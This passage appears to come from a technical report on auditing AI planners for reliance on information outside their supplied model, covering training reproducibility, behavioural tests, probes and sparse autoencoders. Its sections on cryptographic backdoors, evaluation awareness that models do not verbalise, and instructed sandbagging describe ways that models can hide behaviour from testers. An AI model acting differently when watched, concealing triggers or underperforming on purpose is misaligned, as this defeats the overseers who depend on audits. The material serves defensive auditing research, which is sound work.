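Research practice already covers part of the list. Mangannavar and colleagues use one seed per run and one settings file per experiment, and they plan to release these files with the code and a fixed list of software versions. They call the settings files a complete record of what they ran. But their training examples come from a conventional planner, and they skip tasks that it fails to solve within its limit. If the limit is on time, the same files could produce different training data on a slower machine.

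As with explicit search, the strongest evidence comes from an exact rerun on a clean machine, in this case of the training. If the weights come out identical, the code, the model and the seed were enough to produce them. Finzi and colleagues give the inequality K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces something and c is a constant. Here, this means the weights can't contain more information than the model, the training program and the seed combined. Any outside fact in megabytes of unreadable weights must therefore come from a much smaller amount of text, which people can search for unexplained constants.

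GADAR trains in several hours on one graphics processor, so it is practical for an auditor to rerun the training. Rerunning AlphaZero's training would take thousands of chips, and because rounding depends on the order of additions, the weights might not match exactly even if the developer was honest. An auditor could instead recompute a random sample of training steps from saved data and weights. Checking 1,000 of AlphaZero's 700,000 steps would almost certainly expose a developer who had added outside data to 1% of all the steps. If the developer had tampered with only one step, the chance of catching it would be about 0.14%, and each step used 4,096 positions, which is more than enough to encode a message.

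## Testing a planner by changing the model it is given

If a developer refuses to release the training records, or the training run is too expensive to repeat, an outside auditor can only give the planner a model and read the plan. The auditor can still change the model in a way that has a predictable effect on a planner that reasons only within it, then check whether the plan changes as predicted. Such tests are most useful for distilled policies and other networks, because an explicit search produces logs and certificates that provide stronger evidence.

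### Renaming and reordering

A renaming test changes the names in a model but not its rules. If a planner P uses only its model M, then applying a renaming σ should give P(σM) = σP(M), the old plan with the new names. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) calls a function equivariant if reordering its input reorders its output in the same way, and invariant if the output doesn't change. A warehouse plan contains direction words but no cell names, so renaming the cells should leave it unchanged.

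Suppose the planner normally goes right and then up column 2. An auditor renames the bottom cell of column 2 from "c2" to "forklift_crossing", and the planner now goes up column 1. Both routes cost 10, so the auditor can detect the effect of the name only by comparing the two routes.

A planner that changes its route when a cell is renamed "forklift_crossing" may be using something it learned about forklifts in training, but a search that breaks ties by the alphabetical order of cell names can also change its route after any renaming. The auditor should try meaningless names too. If "zq7" changes the route as often as "forklift_crossing", the name's meaning probably doesn't matter. If the planner makes random choices, the auditor needs many runs with each version. Graph networks that ignore object names pass this test by design, while planners built on language models are the most likely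 to fail it.

A reordering test lists the same facts and actions in a different order. A planner that reasons only within its supplied model should return the same plan if its designers fixed a tie-breaking rule, and otherwise an equally good one. In the warehouse, a search might go right first if the file lists "right" before "up", and go up first if the order is reversed. This is harmless unless an engineer chose the order to account for the building's forklifts.

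Designers can make both tests unnecessary with a small program that replaces all names with random numbers, shuffles the lines, runs the planner and translates the plan back. Versions of the file that differ only in names or line order then produce the same distribution of scrambled files, so those differences can't affect the probability of any plan. As with the graph networks, the planner can still use outside knowledge that depends only on the layout.

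### Changing a rule

An auditor can also give the planner a rule that is false in the real world. In the faulty warehouse code described earlier, moving left from the cell above the start led to the goal on the far side of the building. If the auditor deliberately writes this rule into the supplied model, the two-move plan "up, left" becomes the right answer. A planner that still returns a ten-move route is not following the supplied model.

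The planner might never have seen such a jump in training. To check this, the auditor can present the same rules as twenty numbered points and four lettered moves. If the planner finds the shortcut between numbered points but not in the "warehouse", the warehouse wording caused the failure. If it misses the shortcut in both versions, poor training is the more likely cause.

The test needs a change that should alter the plan. Raising the ramp's penalty from 9 to 90 tests very little, because no optimal route uses the ramp even at 9. The change also has to be in the planner's input. *AI in a vat* points out that an agent has access to a world only through its inputs and outputs. A policy that receives only the robot's position therefore can't respond to a changed rule.

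Lowering the ramp's penalty is more informative. With a penalty of p, the straight route costs p + 3 and the detour costs 10, so an optimal planner takes the ramp when p is below 7 and the detour when it is above 7. If a planner instead switches to the detour when p is between 4 and 5, it is acting as if the ramp cost 2 to 3 more than it does in the model, or as if the detour cost that much less.

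### Adding irrelevant facts

For the last test, the auditor adds a fact that no action or goal mentions, such as "the supervisor is at the east door", then changes "east" to "west". A confined planner returns the same route both times. Bollig describes a similar requirement for fair networks, which must not use sensitive features when assigning credit or jobs.

If the planner goes up column 1 in one case and column 2 in the other, it is connecting supervisors with routes, although nothing in the model connects them. This doesn't break information confinement, because the supervisor's position is now part of the supplied model, but it shows how the planner might use the same fact if it arrived through another channel. The auditor should limit the search by number of states rather than by time, because extra text could change the plan by using up time.

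### Recovering a model from choices

Varying the ramp's penalty lets us infer one number from the planner's choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its choices can reveal what all of its actions do.

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, where the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Actions may have random results, but the probabilities stay fixed. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach this cell, then move up, then land in that cell", or a choice among several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

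Let P be the probability that a given action leads from state s to state s′. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof assumes that the agent doesn't choose at random, but makes no assumption about its design or training.

To obtain the estimate, the auditor offers the agent two ways to succeed and watches its first move. Suppose the warehouse robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that "up" from the start works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The agent may either:

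- begin with "up", then return to the start ten times and try "up" each time, with at most k of the ten tries working; or
- begin with "right", then do the same, with more than k of the ten tries working.

The first move commits the agent to one of the two. The auditor repeats the question with different values of k.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
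|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | up |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | up |

An optimal agent switches to "up" at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10, which happens to be exact. A goal with ten tries has depth 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.14. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to 0.20. With a thousand tries and an optimal agent, the bound falls to 0.014.

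If an action's result is certain, P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero. Any agent with a failure rate below 100% avoids an option that cannot succeed, so even a poor agent's choices reveal such results exactly. In the ordinary warehouse, where wheels don't slip, one question per move would be enough to check all 48 legal moves.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results reveal nothing about these probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that is.

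### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. In this version, the agent chooses between betting that a given result will occur n times in a row and betting that it will fail to occur k times in a row. Each agent learned a model from between 500 and 10,000 random steps and then planned with it. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities for three amounts of experience, with ten agents for each.

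| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals barely helped with the least experienced agents, probably because their own models were poor. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts.

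These agents planned with an explicit model, so the experiment doesn't show that the procedure works on a network without one. The errors also measure distance from the true environment, whereas an auditor checking confinement would want the distance from the model the agent was using.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The ten-try question above covers 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, while the simpler goals offer only two sequences. The error still shrinks in proportion to log n/n. The theorem holds even if the agent can't see the full state, but only for goals that refer to the true state. If goals refer only to what the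 agent observes, an agent can be optimal without a model of the world behind its observations.

### Comparing the recovered model with the supplied one

An auditor could use this procedure to check whether a planner acts on its supplied model, though this use of the theorem is untested. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. The auditor would supply a model, ask the either-or questions and look for differences between the supplied and recovered models that are larger than the bound. If a planner ignored the false rule about moving left, the recovered model would lack that one move, and the auditor could see exactly where the planner departs from its instructions.

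The procedure requires a planner that accepts such goals, and many planners accept only a single target state. It recovers the effects of actions but not their costs, and it covers only states that can be described in the questions. A planner that breaks ties using the supervisor's position could still answer every question correctly, and the procedure would then recover the supplied model exactly. A match is therefore evidence that the planner follows the model's rules, but not that it uses no other information.

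*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one setting may not be enough to predict its choices in another. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and its internal model correctly predicts the results of both. Some patients then start taking a second drug that keeps their blood pressure at a good level. At least two internal models fit all the earlier observations but predict different results for these patients.

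| | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second drug, under either internal model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under internal model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under internal model B | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose treatment 1 if it uses model A and treatment 0 if it uses model B, and observers can't tell which model it uses. In this simple case, they can rule out a treatment only if two probabilities add up to more than 1: the probability that a patient on the other treatment has good blood pressure and recovers, and the probability that a patient on the treatment being ruled out has good blood pressure and doesn't recover. Here the sums are 0.6 and 0.2, so observers can't rule out either treatment. A sum can exceed 1 only if good blood pressure was already present in more than half of the observed cases. If observers know that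 something has changed but not how, they can't rule out any choice.

A planner might pass every test while a supervisor is in the building and behave differently when nobody is there. Behavioural tests alone can't rule this out, but an auditor who has checked the planner's inputs may know that it can't detect whether a supervisor is there.

### What a run of passed tests is worth

If a planner passes n independent tests without failing, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n for large n. A planner that fails each test with probability p passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 passes, the limit is 0.1%, so a planner that computes 10,000 routes a day could still fail about ten times a day.

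The bound applies only to tasks drawn from the same distribution as the tests. It also requires fresh tasks, because if developers fix each failure and rerun the same tests, the passes are no longer independent evidence.

Rare triggers are a bigger problem. With the range of shelves and penalties assumed earlier, the warehouse has 10²⁰ possible layouts. If a planner fails on just one of them, three billion random tests have about a 3 in 100 billion chance of finding it. The bound is still correct, because the failure rate on random layouts is tiny, but someone who knows that layout can cause a failure whenever they like.

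### Backdoors that tests can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can hide such triggers from any realistic amount of testing. The method adds a backdoor to an existing classifier using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. The key holder can turn any input into a trigger by slightly changing it, for example by altering the last digits of a loan amount. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, and seeing some triggers doesn't help the tester make new ones.

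In two simple kinds of network built on random features, an auditor can't detect the backdoor even with the full weights and training data. The developer runs the normal training program on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor can prevent this by supplying the random numbers, which is another reason to draw the training seed in public. Further training and added noise are weaker remedies. The signature backdoor survives further training. Adding noise to the input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and noise in a planner's costs could change which plan is best.

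A more recent result limits what attackers can do if they control only the labels in the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the network must learn the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attack and the defence succeeded when the rule was learnable and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of triggers to begin with, and the result covers reconstructing a known backdoor, not discovering one. Auditors should still worry most about who controls the weights and the random numbers.

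### Proving an invariance for every input

A formal proof covers all inputs in a stated range, including rare triggers. To check renaming, the verifier runs two copies of a network F, one on the original input x and one on the renamed input Tx. It tries to prove that F(Tx) − T′F(x) = 0 throughout the range, where T′ applies the same renaming to the output. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes such a check using branch and bound, which divides the range into smaller regions until the property is proved or disproved in each one. The check also works for permutations of the nodes in a graph network.

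Twenty cells can be renamed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, but only two renamings need checking. Every renaming is a combination of two operations: swapping the first two cells, and moving each cell one place along, with the last going to the front. If the network passes the checks for both operations on every grid, it passes for all renamings.

The size of the network matters much more. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current tools and rules. The competition's problems include aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But questions about networks as large as VGG-16 usually concern small changes to a single image. Renaming invariance has to hold for every grid, and checking it requires two copies of the network,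 so proofs are probably realistic for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons, not for those with millions of weights. Until version 2.0 this year, the competition's standard language couldn't express a property that compares two runs of one network.

Rounding also limits what a proof guarantees, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. The competition therefore has a separate category for counterexamples that work only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Renaming cells can change the order in which a planner adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences might change how a network breaks a tie, even if it has a valid proof.

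Bollig's lecture notes show that an algorithm can, in principle, decide a broad class of properties for feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. They also show that even a basic question is undecidable for recurrent networks, which have memory and include the Sokoban agent.

The backdoor result also limits verification. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing backdoored networks from honest ones is infeasible for the random-feature networks in their result. A correct verifier would never approve a backdoored network as free of triggers, so if it were also fast and approved honest networks, it would distinguish the two. A fast, correct verifier must therefore withhold approval from nearly all honest networks of that kind too.

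## Probing internal representations for things outside the model

An auditor who has a planner's weights can search the network for knowledge of things outside the supplied model. Only this kind of search tests representation confinement directly, because a network may represent supervisors without that changing its plans. The usual tool is a probe, which can provide good evidence that a network represents something, but showing that it doesn't is much harder.

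### From inputs to a verdict

The rules of chess don't mention how good the players are, but people's moves reflect it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network with 50 million weights to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million online games. Karvonen then probed it for the players' skill, which took four steps:

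1. Choose two groups of inputs that differ in the concept. Karvonen used games by players rated below 1550 and above 2050. Ideally, each input has a partner that is identical except for the concept, but real games don't come in such pairs.
2. Run the network on every input and record its activations. In this network, each layer produces 512 numbers.
3. Train a linear classifier on the activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a group according to whether the total exceeds a threshold.
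4. Test the classifier on inputs it didn't train on. The best one chose the right group 90.5% of the time.

The same kind of probe scored 69.3% on a network with random weights, probably because that network's activations still preserve some information about the moves. Training therefore accounts for about 21 points of the result.

A probe can also learn the task by itself, especially if it is large. An auditor can detect this with a control task. For a warehouse network, the auditor might give every cell name a random label and use the same labels in training and testing. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorized them. If the probe does about as well on the real concept as on the random labels, its score on the concept is not evidence about the network.

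A probe may also succeed because the information was already easy to read in the input. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learned to simulate Atari games. Zhang measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. In Breakout, a linear probe could read the paddle's position straight from the screen's pixels with an R² of 0.999, so finding it inside the network shows little about what the network learned. The ball's horizontal position had an R² of −1.31 from the pixels but 0.85 inside IRIS, so IRIS had made it much easier to read. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make this comparison part of their definition of a learned world model. An auditor who probes a warehouse network for information about workers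 should also check how well the same probe does on the input grid.

An intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe found. Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the chess network's activations and had it play a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from boards scrambled by 20 random moves. Its win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen also erased a piece from the network's internal board without changing the written record. After the edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, up from about 41%. Random damage would be unlikely to produce such a specific change. Zhang's intervention is less convincing. Pushing activations further along a probe's direction changed IRIS's predictions more, but pushing them in an unrelated direction might have done the same.

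### Encoded but unused

A network can represent a concept that has little effect on its output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared the parts of a network that a probe relies on with the parts that determine the network's answer. Disabling parts that mattered only to the probe made its score collapse but rarely changed the answer, while disabling parts that mattered only to the answer always changed the answer and barely affected the probe's score.

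Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found a similar gap in Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a person of a given rating would make. They selected positions where it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. It chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at ratings from 1800 to 1999. They also trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, which were about 96% accurate on average and whose accuracy hardly varied with the rating.

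Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's last layer, which contains 8.2% of its weights. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose to 82.8%. Developers may say that their planner never uses what it has learned about supervisors. Even if information confinement holds for now, this result suggests that a little retraining could bring that knowledge into use.

### Why finding nothing proves little

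If an auditor probes a warehouse network for supervisors and the probe does no better than chance, the network may still represent them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. For example, two activations, x and y, might have the same sign when a supervisor is present and opposite signs otherwise. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, neither activation alone predicts whether a supervisor is present, and no weighted sum of the two separates the cases, but the product xy is positive only when a supervisor is present.

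Networks can store information nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe may miss it. In one late layer of DIAMOND, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, while a small neural network reading the same activations reached 0.91. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested probes that can also multiply pairs of activations. On one language task, these probes scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear probes.

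The network may also represent a concept differently from how the auditor defined it. Lee and colleagues describe a network that had learned the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces were only 62% to 75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, because the network represented pieces relative to the player whose turn it was. A warehouse network might similarly have no direction for "supervisor" but a clear one for "cell where robots get stopped".

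The auditor may also have looked in the wrong layer. In Karvonen's network, probes for skill worked best at the last layer, while probes for the board worked best at an earlier one. Probing every layer solves this but raises the chance of a false alarm. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) ran sets of 24 uncorrected tests on activations that were pure noise, and got at least one false alarm 83% to 95% of the time.

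Finally, probes can detect only the concepts that researchers chose to test for. Each layer of Maia-2 outputs 1,024 numbers. Even with linear probes for all 172 concepts on the same layer, the activations could vary in at least 852 independent directions without changing any probe's score. Lee and Kondor call such directions invisible to the probes.

### How many examples a null result needs

A probe can also miss a real representation if it has too few examples, but a statistical calculation can show how many are enough. Hai and Li calculated this number for probes for gender, race, religion and age in language models. They measure a probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random input from one group than to a random input from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

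When every sentence mentioned a demographic group, the probes reached an AUC of 1.000 for all four attributes in all six models. When only 30% of the sentences mentioned one and the probe had 300 examples, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. The models were the same, so a low score can simply mean that few of the examples contain what the probe is meant to detect.

In their formula, α is the share of inputs that carry any trace of the concept, and n is the number of test examples, split equally between the two groups. The separation s is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two groups' average activations among the inputs that carry a trace.

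For a weak trace, the best linear probe exceeds an AUC of 0.5 by about αs/(2√π). Chance alone makes the measured AUC vary with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). To be reliably detectable, the excess must be several times larger than this variation. Solving for α gives the threshold

α* ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n).

The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the false-alarm and miss rates the auditor will accept. If both rates are 5%, each value is 1.645, so the numerator is 2.05 × 3.29 ≈ 6.74. With 1,000 examples and a separation of 1, α* is 6.74/31.6, or about 21%. If more than 21% of the inputs carried such a trace, the best linear probe would detect it at least 95% of the time, so a null result is good evidence against a trace that common. The auditor can conclude little about rarer traces.

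| Test examples | Threshold if s = 0.5 | Threshold if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no share is enough | 67% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 7% |

For a planner, α would be the share of grids on which the network's activations contain some trace of the supervisor. If α is 1% and the separation is 1, the auditor needs (6.74/0.01)² ≈ 455,000 examples. A program can generate that many grids, but labels such as "workers stand here" have to come from real buildings, and few firms have thousands of buildings.

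The formula is also optimistic because it assumes the best possible linear probe. In Hai and Li's simulations, probes trained on examples needed a trace about 2 to 2.5 times as common. The auditor must also assume a value for s, so a null result rules out only traces at least that strong. The calculation assumes that the two groups form simple clusters and doesn't rule out encodings like the x and y example. More flexible probes can find some of those, but they need more data. With 300 examples, Hai and Li's linear probes detected the concept in 69 of 72 settings, while two kinds of non-linear probe detected it in 46 and 53.

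### A test case: "I am being evaluated"

Evaluation awareness means a model recognizes that somebody is testing it. A maths question doesn't include the reason for asking it, so this recognition concerns something outside the task, as a warehouse planner's awareness of its supervisor would.

A model's writing doesn't reliably show whether it has noticed a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of mentioning an evaluation without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

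In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama 3.3 70B from pairs of inputs. They averaged the activations for each side of the pairs and used the difference as the probe's direction. Probes from six training sets reached AUCs between 0.642 and 0.829 at their best layers. One that scored 0.816 beat a random direction (0.517) and a rule based on prompt length (0.584). The team chose the best layers using the same data that produced these scores, so the scores are probably a little high.

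*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built probes for six open models from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, the probe distinguished benchmark questions from real chats with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a language model judged that at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and its scores for individual prompts barely correlated with the probe's. Pushing activations towards the "evaluation" side did make models mention evaluation more often.

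Donnelly and colleagues instead trained a model to show when it believed it was being evaluated. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they hold this belief. Further training suppressed any mention of this in the model's reasoning. The team labelled each prompt by whether the sign appeared in the answer, then tested whether probes could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUC of only 0.661 across four sets of prompts. The Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely later on, reached 0.717.

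### Why the results disagree

Heidari and colleagues labelled each prompt by its source, so every benchmark question counted as an evaluation whether or not the model recognized it as one. Donnelly and colleagues instead labelled each prompt by the model's reaction.

Suppose an auditor has 100 chats and 100 multiple-choice benchmark questions, and the model recognizes half the questions as tests. A probe that detects only multiple-choice formatting separates the questions from the chats perfectly, with an AUC of 1. But it doesn't separate the questions the model recognized from the ones it didn't, so its AUC on that task is 0.5.

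Something like this probably happened when both teams tested a probe built with the same recipe from earlier work, using 16 contrasting pairs. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer when the label was the prompt's source, but had a median score of 0.485 when the label was the model's reaction. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found, in one model, that such probes may respond to a benchmark's layout rather than to being tested. There may still be a real signal, since *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work by Devbunova that recovered one by varying format and context separately.

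The § sign is an imperfect label too. The model added it to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but only 5.0% on HarmBench, a safety test. The model seems to add the sign more for exam-like questions than for suspicious requests, so some awareness may go unmarked. The team also built the probes on the original Qwen model, before the extra training, which may have moved the relevant directions. On one of the four sets, even the prompt's first word predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so high scores there may have little to do with awareness.

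The low score still matters for confinement. Donnelly and colleagues knew that the model distinguished tests from ordinary requests because they had trained it to signal the difference. If probes often miss a distinction known to be there, their failure to find a representation of a supervisor in another network is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent one.

### Searching without a list

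Some methods don't require the auditor to name a concept in advance. A sparse dictionary, usually learned by a network called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and nearly all the f values are zero for any one input. People work out what a feature means by looking at the inputs where its f value is high. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Amplifying it made the model write about the bridge.

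These features can capture information that affects behaviour. In Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues amplified features related to the relevant chess concepts. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

However, the labels can be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, then tried to restore its accuracy by amplifying features. The best feature recovered about 25% of the lost accuracy. A feature labelled as Japanese emoticons and cute expressions recovered about 21%, while one about emphasizing accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect. An auditor who searched for representations of supervisors by reading only the labels could easily skip the relevant feature. The sum is also only approximate, so it may leave out a faint representation.

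An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it what those activations represent. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without revealing it, and then tested activation oracles on these models.

| Oracle's training activations came from | Secret words recovered |
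|---|---|
| the original model, with no secret | 94% |
| a model with a different secret word | 71% |
| a model with the same secret word | 35% |

In experiments with models trained only on the secret-word game, an oracle trained on the "leaf" model often failed to report "leaf" but could still report "moon", even when one model was hiding both. A linear probe could still recover the secret word from the oracle's own activations. The failure arose when the oracle turned those activations into words. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers partly restored its answers.

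If an auditor trains an oracle on a planner whose activations always carry a trace of the same supervisor, the oracle may learn to leave the supervisor out of its answers. Training it on several planners from different buildings might help, but auditors would need to test that before relying on it. Oracles start as copies of the model they read, so the method suits planners built on language models better than small networks that output only moves.

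In Donnelly and colleagues' test, the best oracle reading had a median AUC of 0.632. The same model without oracle training reached 0.580 when the researchers also chose its best reading, so the training added little.

### Probing a planner for what its model omits

The studies of planners described earlier probed for things inside the supplied model, such as a Sokoban agent's future box movements and Leela's later moves. Zhang probed learned simulators only for balls, paddles, opponents and scores, which are all part of the games. Karvonen's chess network is the closest example to a planner representing something outside its model, because it represents players' skill, which is not part of the rules. It learned this from human games, where a player's skill helps to predict the next move. But it predicts text rather than planning from a supplied model, and none of these studies tested a planner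 for an entity that its model leaves out.

A suitable experiment could use simulated warehouses. A program generates random grids and places a supervisor's desk in each one by a hidden rule, but omits the desk from the grid the planner receives. The desk stands beside the widest gap between shelves in one world and beside the narrowest in the other. Simulated drivers choose among the shortest routes by keeping away from the desk. The experimenters then train ten networks on the routes from each world, using the same grids for both.

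Next, the experimenters use new grids to probe all twenty networks for where the first world's rule would put the desk. The probe should do better on networks from the first world. Both groups of networks receive the same grids, so the grids alone can't explain a difference. Each network counts as one observation, however many grids they test it on.

Ten more networks would learn from an exact search with a fixed tie-breaking rule. No desk could have influenced these networks, so they would be used to measure the method's false-alarm rate. In further groups, only 10% or 1% of the routes would avoid the desk. These groups would show how weak an influence the probe can detect and provide a measured value of s for Hai and Li's formula.

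The experimenters should choose the layer and type of probe on one set of grids and report the score on another. They would then intervene by shifting a network's activations from "desk beside column 1" to "desk beside column 2" and check whether the route changes as expected from the drivers' habits. A shift of the same size in a random direction would be the control. A positive result might mean that the network represents only "cells to avoid" and not desks, but it would still show that a fact about the building had reached the planner.

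The best version of this test would be blind. One team would flip a coin for each of twenty networks to decide whether a desk influences its training data, and another team would have to identify the affected networks. Guessing would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts. In a second round, the first team would secretly choose a different object, to test whether sparse dictionaries or activation oracles can find something that nobody listed.

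No one can retrain a real planner in a world where the supervisor's desk stood somewhere else, so auditors would have to calibrate the method on these simulated networks. If probes reliably found a desk that affected 1% of the simulated routes, finding no desk in a similar network trained on real logs would be some evidence that the desk had little effect on the real routes. If the probes missed a desk that affected 10%, an auditor would do better to examine the training records.

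## Whether planners built on pretrained language models can be confined

A pretrained language model has information about supervisors before anyone supplies a grid, so representation confinement fails. Showing this doesn't require a probe, because the model answers questions about supervisors in plain English.

Validity and information confinement may still be achievable, depending on what developers let the language model do. It can write the plan as text. In LLM+P, it translates a description of the task into a formal model and leaves the search to a classical planner. It can also write a program that contains both a model and a planner. All of these give it more influence than LeanPlan, in which it writes only a heuristic.

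### Plans written as text

A validator can check a written plan by executing it in the supplied model, regardless of how the plan was produced. Without this check, a language model that does all the planning itself gives no guarantee that its plans are valid, as *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) points out. The validator catches invalid plans, so they only waste effort.

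Until recently, pretrained language models were weak planners. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025), the best language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced a valid plan for 16.87% of 160 problems, while a classical planner solved 86.25%.

Newer models do far better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models without tools on 360 new tasks from eight domains of the 2023 planning competition, including some with more than 400 blocks to stack. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the tasks. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The language models used far more computing power. A validator confirmed every plan counted as a solution, including some with more than 200 steps.

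If a language model also claims that its plan is the shortest, that claim needs a separate lower-bound certificate.

Information confinement is harder to achieve. A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and anything it learned in training can affect which valid plan it produces. Researchers have studied part of this influence by replacing the meaningful names in a task with meaningless ones.

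### Meaningless names

In Blocksworld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but gives the actions unrelated names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome". A classical planner does equally well on both because it treats names as arbitrary labels. Early language models failed almost completely without the familiar names.

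Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their 360 tasks with a random string and ran the models again.

| Model | Tasks solved with normal names | Tasks solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |

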